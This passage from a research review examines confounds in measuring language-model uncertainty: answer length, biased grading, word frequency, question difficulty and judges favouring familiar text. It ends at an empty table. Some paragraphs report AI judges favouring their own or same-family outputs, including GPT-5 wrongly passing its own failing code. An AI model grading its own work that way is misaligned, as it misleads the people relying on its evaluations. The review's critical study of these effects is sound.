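At a probability of 0.9 per token, sequence likelihood drops from 0.73 for three tokens to 0.35 for ten, whether or not the answer is true. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of tokens would fix this if every token added about the same amount of doubt. But most tokens in a long answer, such as the second half of a name or words repeated from the question, add almost none. If an answer is just a year with a probability of 0.5, its geometric mean is 0.5. If the same year ends a ten-token sentence whose other tokens each have a probability of 0.99, the mean is 0.92, so the longer answer looks much safer even though the doubt about the year is the same. *LBR* (2026) describes this effect in language models that recommend items, where dividing by length can inflate the scores of items with long titles.

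*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured length bias in uncertainty scores for translations by Llama 3.1 8B. On one German–English set, with scores and lengths rescaled, uncertainty from sequence likelihood rose with length at a slope of 0.45, while uncertainty from perplexity and mean token entropy fell, with slopes of −0.08 and −0.11. The last two measures average over tokens, which made the bias much smaller but reversed its direction.

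The number of tokens also depends on how the tokenizer splits words. In the grammar tests of *Under the Influence* (2026), "himself" takes two tokens while the other reflexive pronouns take one. Dividing each sentence's score by its token count can therefore change which sentence scores higher for reasons unrelated to grammar.

### When the grading has the same bias

To compute an AUROC, researchers need to know which answers are right. For open questions, many have used ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. Precision is the length of that series divided by the length of the answer, and recall is its length divided by the length of the reference. The F1 score combines the two, and researchers commonly count an answer as correct if its F1 is at least 0.3.

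*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives an example in which the question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and the reference is "1813". A model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." One of its twelve words matches, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{12} \times 1}{\frac{1}{12} + 1} \approx 0.15$$

and ROUGE-L marks a correct answer wrong. The bare reply "1813" would score 1. A short wrong answer can also pass. "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

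Santilli and colleagues work out what grading errors do to the AUROC. Let $p$ be the share of answers marked right that really are right, and $q$ the share of answers marked wrong that really are wrong. If the errors have nothing to do with the confidence signal, their formula simplifies to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{measured}} = 0.5 + (p + q - 1)(\text{AUROC}_{\text{true}} - 0.5)$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.8$, every signal keeps 70% of its advantage over chance. True values of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.71 and 0.64, so the better signal still scores higher. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports an equivalent result for random errors in a balanced data set.

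This no longer holds when the grading and the signal share a bias. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each group are correct. The grading method makes no mistakes on the short answers but marks 30 of the 50 correct long answers as wrong.

| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right, marked right | 50 | 20 |
| Right, marked wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong, marked wrong | 50 | 50 |

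A signal that gives high confidence to every short answer and low confidence to every long one contains no information about truth here, so its true AUROC is 0.50. Its AUROC measured against these marks is 0.66, because 50 of the 70 answers marked right are short and 80 of the 130 marked wrong are long. A second signal, unrelated to length, has a true AUROC of 0.70 but a measured AUROC of 0.65, which is lower than the length signal's. If the same 30 marking errors had been split equally between short and long answers, the length signal's measured AUROC would have stayed at 0.50.

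Santilli and colleagues found this pattern when they compared uncertainty methods on four models of about 7 billion parameters, which answered questions from four datasets in one brief sentence each. Token and character counts competed well with the real methods when the grading used word overlap or embedding similarity, but they came last when language models did the grading.

To find out which grading method to trust, the researchers had four people rate each of 450 answers. Grading by language models matched the human ratings most closely. A strict version of ROUGE-L came second. It uses only recall, so extra words don't lower an answer's score. The rankings of the uncertainty methods were also more stable under these grading methods.

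### Length against other detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* tests how well answer length alone can detect errors, using Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question sets. Answers were graded with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o mini. Scores from several error detectors correlated strongly with answer length. For Eigenscore, which measures how much the activations of repeated answers vary, the correlation was 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral. For semantic entropy, it was 0.44 and 0.63. For perplexity, it was 0.84 in Llama but −0.42 in Mistral, so researchers can't assume that a score has the same length bias in every model.

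When the prompt included five worked examples and GPT-4o mini graded the answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama, and semantic entropy had 0.77. For Mistral, the figures were 0.71 and 0.73. Semantic entropy was therefore only slightly better than average length, at least when each was used alone.

Without worked examples, the choice of grading made a large difference, especially for Mistral. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three question sets.

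| Model and signal | Graded by ROUGE-L | Graded by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, length of one answer | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Llama, perplexity | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Llama, semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Mistral, length of one answer | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Mistral, perplexity | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| Mistral, semantic entropy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Answer length predicts correctness better than semantic entropy does for both models when ROUGE-L is used to grade the answers, but worse for both when GPT-4o mini is used. Mistral often gave wordy answers although it was told to be brief. On NQ-Open, a set of real search questions, only 7.8% of its answers were marked correct under ROUGE-L, compared with 39.0% under GPT-4o mini.

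The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall in perplexity's AUROC on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the drop divided by the lower score. Relative to the original score, the fall is 31%, but perplexity's advantage over chance (an AUROC of 0.5) shrank by about three quarters.

In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any facts. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 with the original answers to 0.964 with four repetitions. Repetition alone shouldn't raise a detector's score in a sound evaluation.

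The paper also compared both kinds of grading with human ratings of 200 answers. The agreement score was 0.72 for GPT-4o mini and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately chose answers that the two methods graded differently, so these scores show which method is more reliable when their grades differ. They would be misleading as estimates of overall accuracy, for which the 450 randomly chosen answers in Santilli and colleagues' study are better evidence.

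### The part of length that is a real signal

Answer length still predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.64 under the better grading, so ROUGE-L does not fully explain the link between them. Refusals may explain some of it, because *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't have enough information" as a wrong answer, and a refusal is usually longer than a name or a date. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama refused 924 of 4,150 questions in one set. But Mistral refused far fewer, and length predicted its errors about as well as Llama's.

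Long responses also have more opportunities for error. If each claim has an independent 5% chance of being false, a response with five claims contains an error 23% of the time, and one with thirty claims does so 79% of the time. Length then predicts which responses contain an error, even though each claim is as reliable in a long response as in a short one. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) reports a similar rise on a data set with widely varying response lengths. For one model, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth.

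Other signals may add little to answer length as a predictor of hallucinations. *HalluCXR* (2026) tested models that interpret chest X-rays. A logistic regression on response length alone predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of 0.843, and adding the model's confidence and two other features raised it only to 0.858. On narrowly targeted questions, where all the answers were short, length did not predict hallucinations (AUROC 0.449).

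### Subtracting the length trend

Vashurin and colleagues' correction, UNCERTAINTY-LINE, applies residualization to length. The first step is to collect a set of model outputs and fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length of the output $|y|$. This requires no grading. The second step is to subtract the line's prediction from the score of each new output:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta)$$

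Suppose the line starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.1 per token. A 10-token output with an uncertainty of 1.5 is 0.3 above the line, while a 30-token output with an uncertainty of 2.6 is 0.6 below it. The longer output is therefore more uncertain by raw score but less uncertain after the correction.

This version suits translation, where the length of the output depends mostly on the length of the source text. In mathematics, longer solutions tend to belong to harder problems, so subtracting the whole trend would throw away useful information. For such tasks, the researchers fit a second line that predicts quality from length, $\hat{q} = \delta|y| + \gamma$, and subtract that too:

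$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha\,|y| + \beta) - (\delta\,|y| + \gamma)$$

If quality falls with length, $\delta$ is negative, and the last term makes long outputs more uncertain again. Fitting this line requires outputs of known quality.

The researchers measure success with the prediction-rejection ratio, which tracks how much average quality improves as a user discards the most uncertain outputs. The ratio is 0 for a random discard order and 1 for a perfect one. The table shows the average change in the ratio after the correction, with translations graded by COMET, an automatic metric.

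| Uncertainty score | Translation | Summaries | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | +0.09 | +0.03 | 0.00 |
| Perplexity | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Mean token entropy | +0.08 | +0.01 | +0.08 |
| Word overlap between samples | 0.00 | +0.03 | 0.00 |

Correcting for length did not improve sequence likelihood in mathematics, probably because its bias against long answers already matched the fall in accuracy as answers got longer. Perplexity improved more because it had favored long answers. But some of that improvement came from using graded solutions to make the correction, since the long ones were more often wrong. Agreement between samples, measured here by word overlap, depended least on length and changed little.

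The translation results rely on the assumption that quality is unrelated to length. Vashurin and colleagues describe their quality metrics as largely independent of length, but their figures show a statistically significant trend in 45 of 72 combinations of model, language set and metric. Most of these trends are small compared with the bias of sequence likelihood, though many are about as large as the bias of perplexity. The metrics may contribute to these trends, since *Penalizing Length* (2025) found that some automatic measures of translation quality have a length bias of their own.

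### The length of a reasoning trace

Models that reason before they answer produce a trace, the text of their intermediate steps. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) treat a long trace as a sign of doubt. They tested six reasoning models, all built from Qwen2.5, on ten question sets. On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence.

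Stated confidence and trace length were only loosely correlated. Devic and colleagues rescaled each signal to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them. For the four larger models, the sum predicted correctness better than either signal alone in 110 of 120 combinations of model, question set and prompt. Each signal therefore contains information about correctness that the other lacks.

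Among 10,000 mathematics questions, trace length predicted errors even when the questions were of the same difficulty level, so difficulty does not fully explain the effect. Training might be another cause. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, divides its feedback by response length, so long wrong answers receive a weaker penalty per token. But when the researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a variant that removes this division, the AUROC of trace length still rose, from 0.558 to 0.591 on average.

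Devic and colleagues conclude that length becomes a useful signal only after a model has been trained to reason. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found otherwise on 500 open-ended mathematics problems. Output length had an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 in all eight models tested, and the highest value came from Gemma 3 27B, which was not trained to reason. Question type mattered more, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple choice, where lengths vary less.

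Other signals can turn out to measure length. Devic and colleagues found that counting words such as "maybe" and "wait" worked about as well as trace length, which suggests that the words express doubt. But a long trace also has room for more of these words. Althoubi counted similar words in the output of Qwen3 8B and got an AUROC of 0.807, but the part of the count that length could not predict scored only 0.474.

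Length also transfers poorly to new tasks. In Althoubi's study, the AUROC of length fell by 0.08 to 0.22 when the questions changed from the original mathematics set to four others. In each of the eight models, this was the largest or joint largest fall of any signal.

Internal signals can remain useful after controlling for length. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) took a reasoning model's activations at the marker that ends its trace and measured how closely they matched directions associated with words of doubt. They multiplied this measurement by average token entropy. The resulting score beat established methods on four benchmarks, with and without controls for length. Because the score combines the two signals, this result alone doesn't show how much the activations contribute.

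### Controls for length

The simplest control is to include length in the baseline and measure how much the new signal adds. *UMAS* (2026) does this for a confidence score designed for systems of several language models. Its baseline contains sequence likelihood, the length of the final answer and the total length of the models' exchange. Adding the new score raised AUROC by an average of 0.041, and the gain was significant in 14 of 20 settings.

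Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues' main result for Gemma does not control for answer length. Their six summaries of token probabilities leave out the number of tokens, so some of the 38 percentage points that activations added could reflect length. TriviaQA answers are short, which limits the problem. Adding the token count to the baseline would be easy. Kumaran's multiple-choice tests without reasoning avoid the problem because every answer is a single digit. In the reasoning models he tested, however, trace length varies and could explain part of the advantage that stated confidence sometimes had over option probability. Althoubi points out that the study did not analyse length.

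A partial correlation can show whether a signal follows length for reasons other than correctness. *The First Token Knows* (2026) tests a confidence score taken from the first token of the answer. For a Llama model, the score's correlation with length was −0.16 on PopQA and −0.23 on TriviaQA. After controlling for whether the answer was right, the correlations were −0.02 and −0.18, so on TriviaQA the score was still correlated with length.

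Researchers can also compare right and wrong answers of similar length. In *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?*, Ansari and Agrahari (2026) had a model insert a false detail into some answers based on retrieved documents, then matched true and false answers by word count. On the matched answers, length alone had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.53, while perplexity reached 0.81 to 0.91. Perplexity therefore measures more than length, but inserted errors may be unusually easy to detect. Perplexity's AUROC averaged only 0.58 on 875 responses that people had checked for unsupported claims and that were not matched by length.

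Matching discards answers that have no counterpart. The alternative is to sort all the answers into groups by length, compute the AUROC within each group and average the results. *UMAS* used four groups, and the AUROC of length alone fell from 0.66 to 0.56. It stayed above 0.50 because lengths still varied within each group. Narrower groups or a length term in the regression would make the control stricter.

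Neither control corrects grading that is biased against long answers, so the labels need a separate check. Exact matching works for numbers and multiple-choice options, provided researchers report how many replies it failed to parse. Althoubi found that these replies tended to be longer, and counting them as wrong makes length look more useful than it is. Open answers usually need a language model to grade them, and its errors can also be related to length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.17 between the length of a text and a language model's errors in judging whether the text was supported. Before relying on such a model for grading, researchers can have people grade a sample of short and long answers and compare the model's error rates on the two.

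## Word frequency, familiar phrasing and question difficulty as confounds

How often a name or phrase appeared in a model's training data is much harder to measure than answer length. Models give common names a high probability whether or not they are right, so frequency is a confound. But models also learn more about common subjects, which makes their answers on those subjects more likely to be correct. Removing the influence of frequency from a confidence signal can therefore remove information about correctness.

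### A famous wrong answer and a rarer right one

Henry Selick directed *The Nightmare Before Christmas*, but the more famous Tim Burton produced it and wrote the story, so Burton's name often appears beside the title. Suppose a model gives Burton a probability of 0.60 and Selick 0.30 when asked for the director. After a neutral prompt such as "The film director", it gives Burton 0.02 and Selick 0.0005. The question multiplies Burton's probability by 30 and Selick's by 600, but Burton's is still higher because it started much higher.

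Holtzman and colleagues' correction divides each answer's probability by its probability after a neutral prompt, and it would pick Selick here. It can fail when the famous answer is right, as with *Edward Scissorhands*, which Burton did direct. Suppose the model gives Burton 0.95 and Selick 0.03 for that film, and gives them 0.02 and 0.0005 after the neutral prompt. The ratios are then 47.5 for Burton and 60 for Selick, so the correction wrongly picks Selick.

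In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode a simple cipher. The model was right 51% of the time when the decoded text was a probable sequence of words and 13% of the time when the text was improbable, although the procedure was the same. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues (2022) found that models answer questions about popular subjects more accurately.

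A subject's popularity predicts whether a model can recall anything about it better than it predicts whether what the model recalls is correct. Cheang and colleagues sorted subjects into three groups by their Wikipedia page views. LLaMA-3-8B completed 5% of prompts correctly in the least popular group and 52% in the most popular. Errors that relied on a learned association with the subject also rose, from 1% to 14%. Correct answers outnumbered these errors by about five to one in the least popular group and four to one in the most popular.

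*Beyond Questions* (2026) found a similar pattern in GPT-5.4. From the least to the most popular group, the share of reference facts the model produced rose from 0.24 to 0.39, while the share of its statements that were correct rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. In DeepSeek V3.2, both shares rose by about 0.1.

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) separates frequency from the fact itself by stating the same fact in both directions. Models recognised the fact more readily when the statement went from a common name to a rare one than the reverse. When both names were common, direction made no significant difference.

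### Testing frequency among wrong answers

Frequency and confidence might be correlated only because models are more often right about common things. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Popular but Wrong* by analyzing wrong answers separately. Six models named the director of a film, the performer of a song or the birthplace of a basketball player. The researchers measured an answer's popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover it, and its association with the question's subject by the number of Wikipedia articles that mention both. Confidence was the average token probability.

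The table gives the range across models of each measure's partial rank correlation with confidence, for wrong answers only. Each correlation controls for the other measure and for the popularity of the question's subject.

| Question | Association with the question | Popularity of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Film director | +0.18 to +0.50 | −0.11 to +0.31 |
| Song performer | +0.14 to +0.66 | −0.01 to +0.21 |
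| Player's birthplace | −0.10 to +0.04 | −0.10 to +0.10 |

For films and songs, models were more confident in a wrong name if it often appeared alongside the title. This effect was no weaker in larger models. On film questions, the correlation was 0.20 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.23 for the 32-billion-parameter version. There was no such link for players' birthplaces, possibly because few articles mention both a player and a birth city.

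Ni and colleagues also report that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but this depends on the type of question. The wrong birthplaces ChatGPT gave had pages in a median of 186 languages, compared with 75 for the true ones. For film directors, the median was 5 for the wrong names and 21 for the right ones.

Adding popularity to the confidence estimate cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.356 to 0.050. Much of that gain could come from lowering confidence in general, since the models were overconfident. The study also covers only token probabilities. The same two measures could be added to the baseline for Gemma's stated confidence on TriviaQA, where many answers are names.

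### Training examples and stated confidence

*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (Xia, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) searches training data for the sources of a model's stated confidence. The study mainly used OLMo, a family of models with public training data. A model answered a question and then gave a probability that its answer was correct. For each case, a word-based search retrieved ten training examples resembling the question and answer, and ten resembling the confidence request and the model's reply.

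The researchers then estimated how much each example influenced the model. The gradient of a model's loss on a text shows which changes to its numbers would make that text more probable. If a training example and the test conversation call for similar changes, the example counts as influential:

$$\psi = \frac{g_{\text{example}} \cdot g_{\text{test}}}{\|g_{\text{example}}\|\,\|g_{\text{test}}\|}$$

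Each question has 100 pairs, each containing one content example and one confidence example. The final score is the number of pairs in which the content example had more influence, divided by the number in which the confidence example had more.

| Model | Ratio | Share of pairs won by content |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B | 0.78 | 44% |
| OLMo2-7B | 1.42 | 59% |
| OLMo-7B | 1.16 | 54% |

The largest model leaned towards texts that merely resemble expressions of confidence, while the two smaller models leaned towards texts about the subject. Xia and colleagues suggest that models may learn to sound confident without learning when confidence is justified.

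The evidence for that is thin. For OLMo2-13B, content examples had the higher average influence even though they had the lower influence in most pairs. The gradient covers the whole conversation, including the question, the answer and the request. Leaving out the confidence figure hardly changed the ratios, which became 0.75, 1.41 and 1.17. The researchers take this as a sign of robustness, but it also means the ratio does little to explain why a model gave one figure rather than another.

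A high ratio would not show that the model judged its answer either, because thousands of articles about a famous person are content examples and could raise confidence through familiarity alone.

### Phrases that move confidence

Wording can also affect confidence through the reasoning a model writes before it answers. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) collected reasoning from seven models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They added "So, the answer is" to each text and measured confidence as the token probability of the chosen option. They used one regression to predict confidence from the frequency of phrases of one to five words, and another to predict whether the answer was correct.

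In a version of DeepSeek R1 built on Qwen, confidence was higher when the reasoning contained "looking", "option" or "options hmm", and lower when it contained "denote", "perhaps" or "really stuck". All the phrases listed for this model had zero weight in the regression for correctness. In two other reasoning models, phrases with a large effect on confidence also often had little or no effect on accuracy.

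A weight of zero is weak evidence that a phrase is unrelated to accuracy, because regressions of this kind can set small effects to exactly zero. Some phrases also identify the question, such as "km upstream" and "pythagorean theorem", which lowered confidence and come from mathematics problems. The mathematics set had five options per question while the other four sets had four, and the extra option alone would tend to lower the probability of the chosen one. Running the regression separately on each set would remove this difference.

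To test causation, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence. ECE fell or stayed the same in all seven models. They then told the models to use those phrases, and they report that this made the models more overconfident, but ECE again fell in five of the seven. Some of the effect must therefore come from changing the prompt, whichever phrases it mentions.

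The instructions to avoid the phrases also changed the answers. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 27% to 50%, so changes in confidence alone can't explain its better calibration. A test that made the phrases less probable during generation, without mentioning them, provides better evidence. This lowered ECE in several models and mostly preserved accuracy.

### Is self-evaluation a judgment of fluency?

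A model that rates its own answer may give it a high rating only because the text is easy for the model to predict. The best evidence on this comes from models judging other models' responses.

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared eight models' verdicts on pairs of chatbot responses with human verdicts. When people preferred GPT-4's response, GPT-4 agreed 94.5% of the time. When people preferred the other response, it agreed 42.5% of the time. The researchers could measure perplexity for six older open models, but not for GPT-4. Most of the six favoured responses with low perplexity, and four did so more strongly than people. In most of them, the preference was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses, which suggests that the judges favoured text because it was familiar rather than because they had written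 it.

A later experiment found that predictability explains part of the preference. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families judge one another's responses, and no model judged its own. Support for a response was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from the same family as the model that wrote it. Judges also gave the tokens in same-family responses about twice the probability on average. Controlling for this predictability reduced the same-family effect by 61%. The researchers measured predictability only on the first 400 characters, so it could still account for some of the remaining 39%.

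Perplexity explains less of a judge's preference in other settings. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied a judge choosing between answers in different languages. The judge's preference correlated at only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity, and the judge still favoured English over Chinese when the two answers had equal perplexity.

A judge may also pick its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On a set of open-ended requests, Qwen2.5 7B favoured its own inferior answers with an average probability of 37.6%, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave the substitutes. For Gemma 2 9B, the probability was 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than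 for the substitutes. About half of the self-preference effects they re-examined lost statistical significance under this control.

Clear criteria do not remove self-preference bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used requirements that a program can check, such as whether code passes a test. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass it if GPT-5 had written the code as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so this ratio compares rare errors. The mistakes in GPT-5's code may also be subtler than those in code from weaker models.

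The probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only a tenth of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, so that confidence cannot be a simple readout of fluency. But familiarity involves more than the likelihood of one string. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when OLMo judged the popularity of people and things, its judgments followed their frequency in the training data more closely than their popularity on Wikipedia. A model could use information about frequency in a confidence rating even when the answer's token probabilities don't reflect it.

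Another test is to add up a model's confidence in rival answers. If a film has one director, only one name is right, so the model's confidence in different names should total no more than 1. If it gives 0.8 to each of three names, the total of 2.4 shows that it is rating plausibility. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) added up Qwen3-8B's P(True) scores for rival answers. The total was often above 1, and it was higher on average for questions the model got wrong. A model that has little knowledge of a subject may rate many answers as plausible, which would make its confidence in any one of them a poor guide to whether that answer is right.

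### What the question alone reveals

A detector can also predict errors from the question alone. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, describe three ways this happens. The first is topic. If a model is good at science and poor at history, a detector can predict errors by identifying history questions. The second is format, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question and almost never on an open one. The third is faulty annotation. If the answer key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, a model that answers "mathematics" is marked wrong, and a detector can learn which types of question have incomplete keys.

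To estimate the total effect, the researchers trained a classifier to predict LLaMA-3-8B's errors from the question alone. Its input was a numerical representation of the question from Sentence-BERT, a model of 22.7 million parameters that can recognise topics and formats but encodes few facts and has no access to LLaMA. The classifier, whose score is the Approximate Question-side Effect, had an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.83 across six question sets, so a detector could score well on these sets without any information about the model.

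They then estimated the contribution of model-side information, such as whether LLaMA knows the fact, with a subtraction:

$$A(\text{model side}) \approx A(\text{probe of LLaMA}) - A(\text{question alone})$$

Here $A$ is the AUROC. The difference is a marginal contribution, meaning what LLaMA's activations add once the question-side information is in place.

The subtraction assumes that the two kinds of information add up. They can't do so literally, because a useless signal has an AUROC of 0.5 and two of them would sum to a perfect score. Measuring each signal from 0.5 fixes this, but not the shrinking of gains as scores approach 1. A different assumption is that the two signals are independent and each follows a bell curve, with the same spread for right and wrong answers. Their scores then combine as

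$$\Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{both}})^2 = \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{question}})^2 + \Phi^{-1}(A_{\text{model}})^2$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability to the matching point on a standard bell curve. The last column of the table applies this formula to the published scores. ParaRel contains short factual questions, and Explain asks for longer answers. In the "new topics" rows, the test questions come from topics that are absent from the training questions.

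| Question set | Question alone | Probe of LLaMA | Difference | Model side, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| ParaRel, new topics | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Explain | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Explain, new topics | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.07 | 0.65 |

On ParaRel, the difference doubles when the topics change. Seo and colleagues conclude that probes use more model-side information when question-side shortcuts are weaker. Under the independence assumption, the model-side signal instead falls from 0.78 to 0.69. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly right, since a model tends to know less about topics it finds hard. The question-only scores are the firmer result because they don't depend on either assumption.

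Sentence-BERT may also miss some question-side information that LLaMA's activations contain, such as how obscure a name is. The subtraction would then count that information as model-side.

Token probabilities transferred better when the researchers told LLaMA to answer in one word. On ParaRel, the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.69 on the original split and 0.73 on new topics, where they outperformed the probe.

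In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after the question and before the first word of the answer, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on general trivia predicted the models' success on other sets of factual questions, and did so better than the models' own stated predictions. This transfer makes it unlikely that the probes relied only on features specific to one data set. But the probes cannot be detecting a judgment of the finished answer, because the model has not yet written one. A probe on post-answer activations therefore has to beat a question-only probe before its result can count as evidence of such a judgment.

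Difficulty can affect a signal even when every answer is right. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) examined mathematics problems that a model had solved. The model's answers and solutions varied more, and its solutions were longer, on the problems that people found harder.

### Comparing answers to the same question

A stricter test compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which keeps the topic, format and difficulty constant. *Inside-Out* (2025) argues for this design because a probe that classifies single statements as true or false may only be detecting uncertainty, while ranking all the candidate answers to one question is much more likely to require knowing the fact.

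Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, show how much question difficulty can affect AUROC. Suppose a model answers two questions ten times each. It gets the first right nine times, and all ten answers get a score of 1. It gets the second right once, and all ten answers get a score of 0. The AUROC is 0.9 over all twenty answers but 0.5 within each question, so the score can't help anyone choose between answers to the same question.

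They applied both tests to five reasoning models, using four measures of token-level certainty on mathematics and science questions. For every model and measure, certainty ranked questions by the model's accuracy better than it separated right from wrong answers to the same question. For GPT-oss-20B, the within-question AUROC was close to chance on all four measures. Information about difficulty appeared early in the response, while the weaker information about correctness came mostly near the end.

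Stated confidence shows a similar gap in agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state the probability that its current attempt would succeed. On household tasks in a text-based environment, training raised the AUROC of its early ratings by 0.05 to 0.10 when all attempts were pooled. The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and still found it harder to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task.

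*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports a more favourable result. It compared only attempts at questions with identical difficulty scores, and stated confidence still had an average AUROC of 0.74 across nine benchmarks and four models. This is good evidence that stated confidence can reflect more than general difficulty. However, the control is looser than comparing attempts at the same question, because two questions with the same score can differ in topic, in how famous the names involved are, and in how hard they are for a particular model.

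Probes have had mixed results when choosing among answers to the same question. Armstrong and colleagues' probe was no better than greedy decoding at picking one of five TriviaQA answers. Kirin tested a probe on 39 questions, each with four answers that included both right and wrong ones. The probe picked a right answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance, but in most cases it could succeed by avoiding an answer that had no readable result. With only readable answers, it was right on 27 of 32 questions, compared with 20.7 expected by chance and 24 for a selector that used only surface features of the text. The three-question lead over that selector is too small to show that the probe used anything beyond surface features.

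When all the answers come from the model itself, within-question tests can use only questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so they leave out the errors it makes every time. To include those errors, researchers have to supply the right answer themselves, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Comparing answers to the same question also does not control for frequency, because the candidate answers can differ in fame. A test could control for fame by using the same pair of names for two questions. Selick directed *The Nightmare Before Christmas* and Burton directed *Edward Scissorhands*, so a score that depended only on how famous each name is would favor the right director for one film and the wrong one for the other. The test would still need a control for association, such as the article counts that Ni and colleagues used, because Burton's name often appears beside both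 titles.

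## What the extra signal is worth in detecting hallucinations

A company that runs a chatbot can already catch some false answers with little extra computation, for example by withholding answers with low sequence likelihood. A stated confidence or a probe is worth adding if it catches errors that these simpler signals miss and doesn't lead the company to withhold too many correct answers. Its value depends on how many of the model's errors look confident and whether the new signal can detect them.

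### Errors that vary and errors that repeat

Semantic entropy and agreement between samples can detect guesses that vary, such as a birthplace that changes from one sample to the next, but not false answers that are the same in every sample.

An error that a model repeats across samples can still be detected if the model rejects the answer when shown it again. Gemma rejected almost a third of its wrong TriviaQA answers this way, but these may mostly be guesses that vary between samples, which comparing the samples would have caught anyway. To measure what this review adds to sampling, researchers would have to count rejections among the errors that repeat in every sample.

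Rewording the question can also expose a repeated error. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call an error a semantic illusion if the model answers correctly under some other wording, instruction or sampling setting. They call it a confabulation if the model is wrong every time and never expresses doubt. Farquhar and colleagues use that word in nearly the opposite sense. Mistral's claim that J.K. Rowling published her own book is a semantic illusion. Ten samples spread over several wordings of that question would probably include the right answer, and spreading the samples takes little extra computation.

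Kim and colleagues tested 14 existing detectors on two models. The detectors flagged openly uncertain replies more often than confident errors, although a reader can spot open uncertainty without a detector. Stated confidence worked best on openly uncertain replies, measures of meaning on semantic illusions, and internal signals on confabulations. This favors probes for the errors that are hardest to catch by other means.

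### How common confident errors are

Estimates vary with the definition of a confident error. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts wrong answers that a model repeats identically in ten samples. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts wrong answers whose token probabilities have a geometric mean of at least 0.95. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) considers only questions that a model can answer correctly when asked plainly, and counts an error as certain if the model's certainty passes the threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones.

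| Study | Models and questions | Confident share of errors |
|---|---|---|
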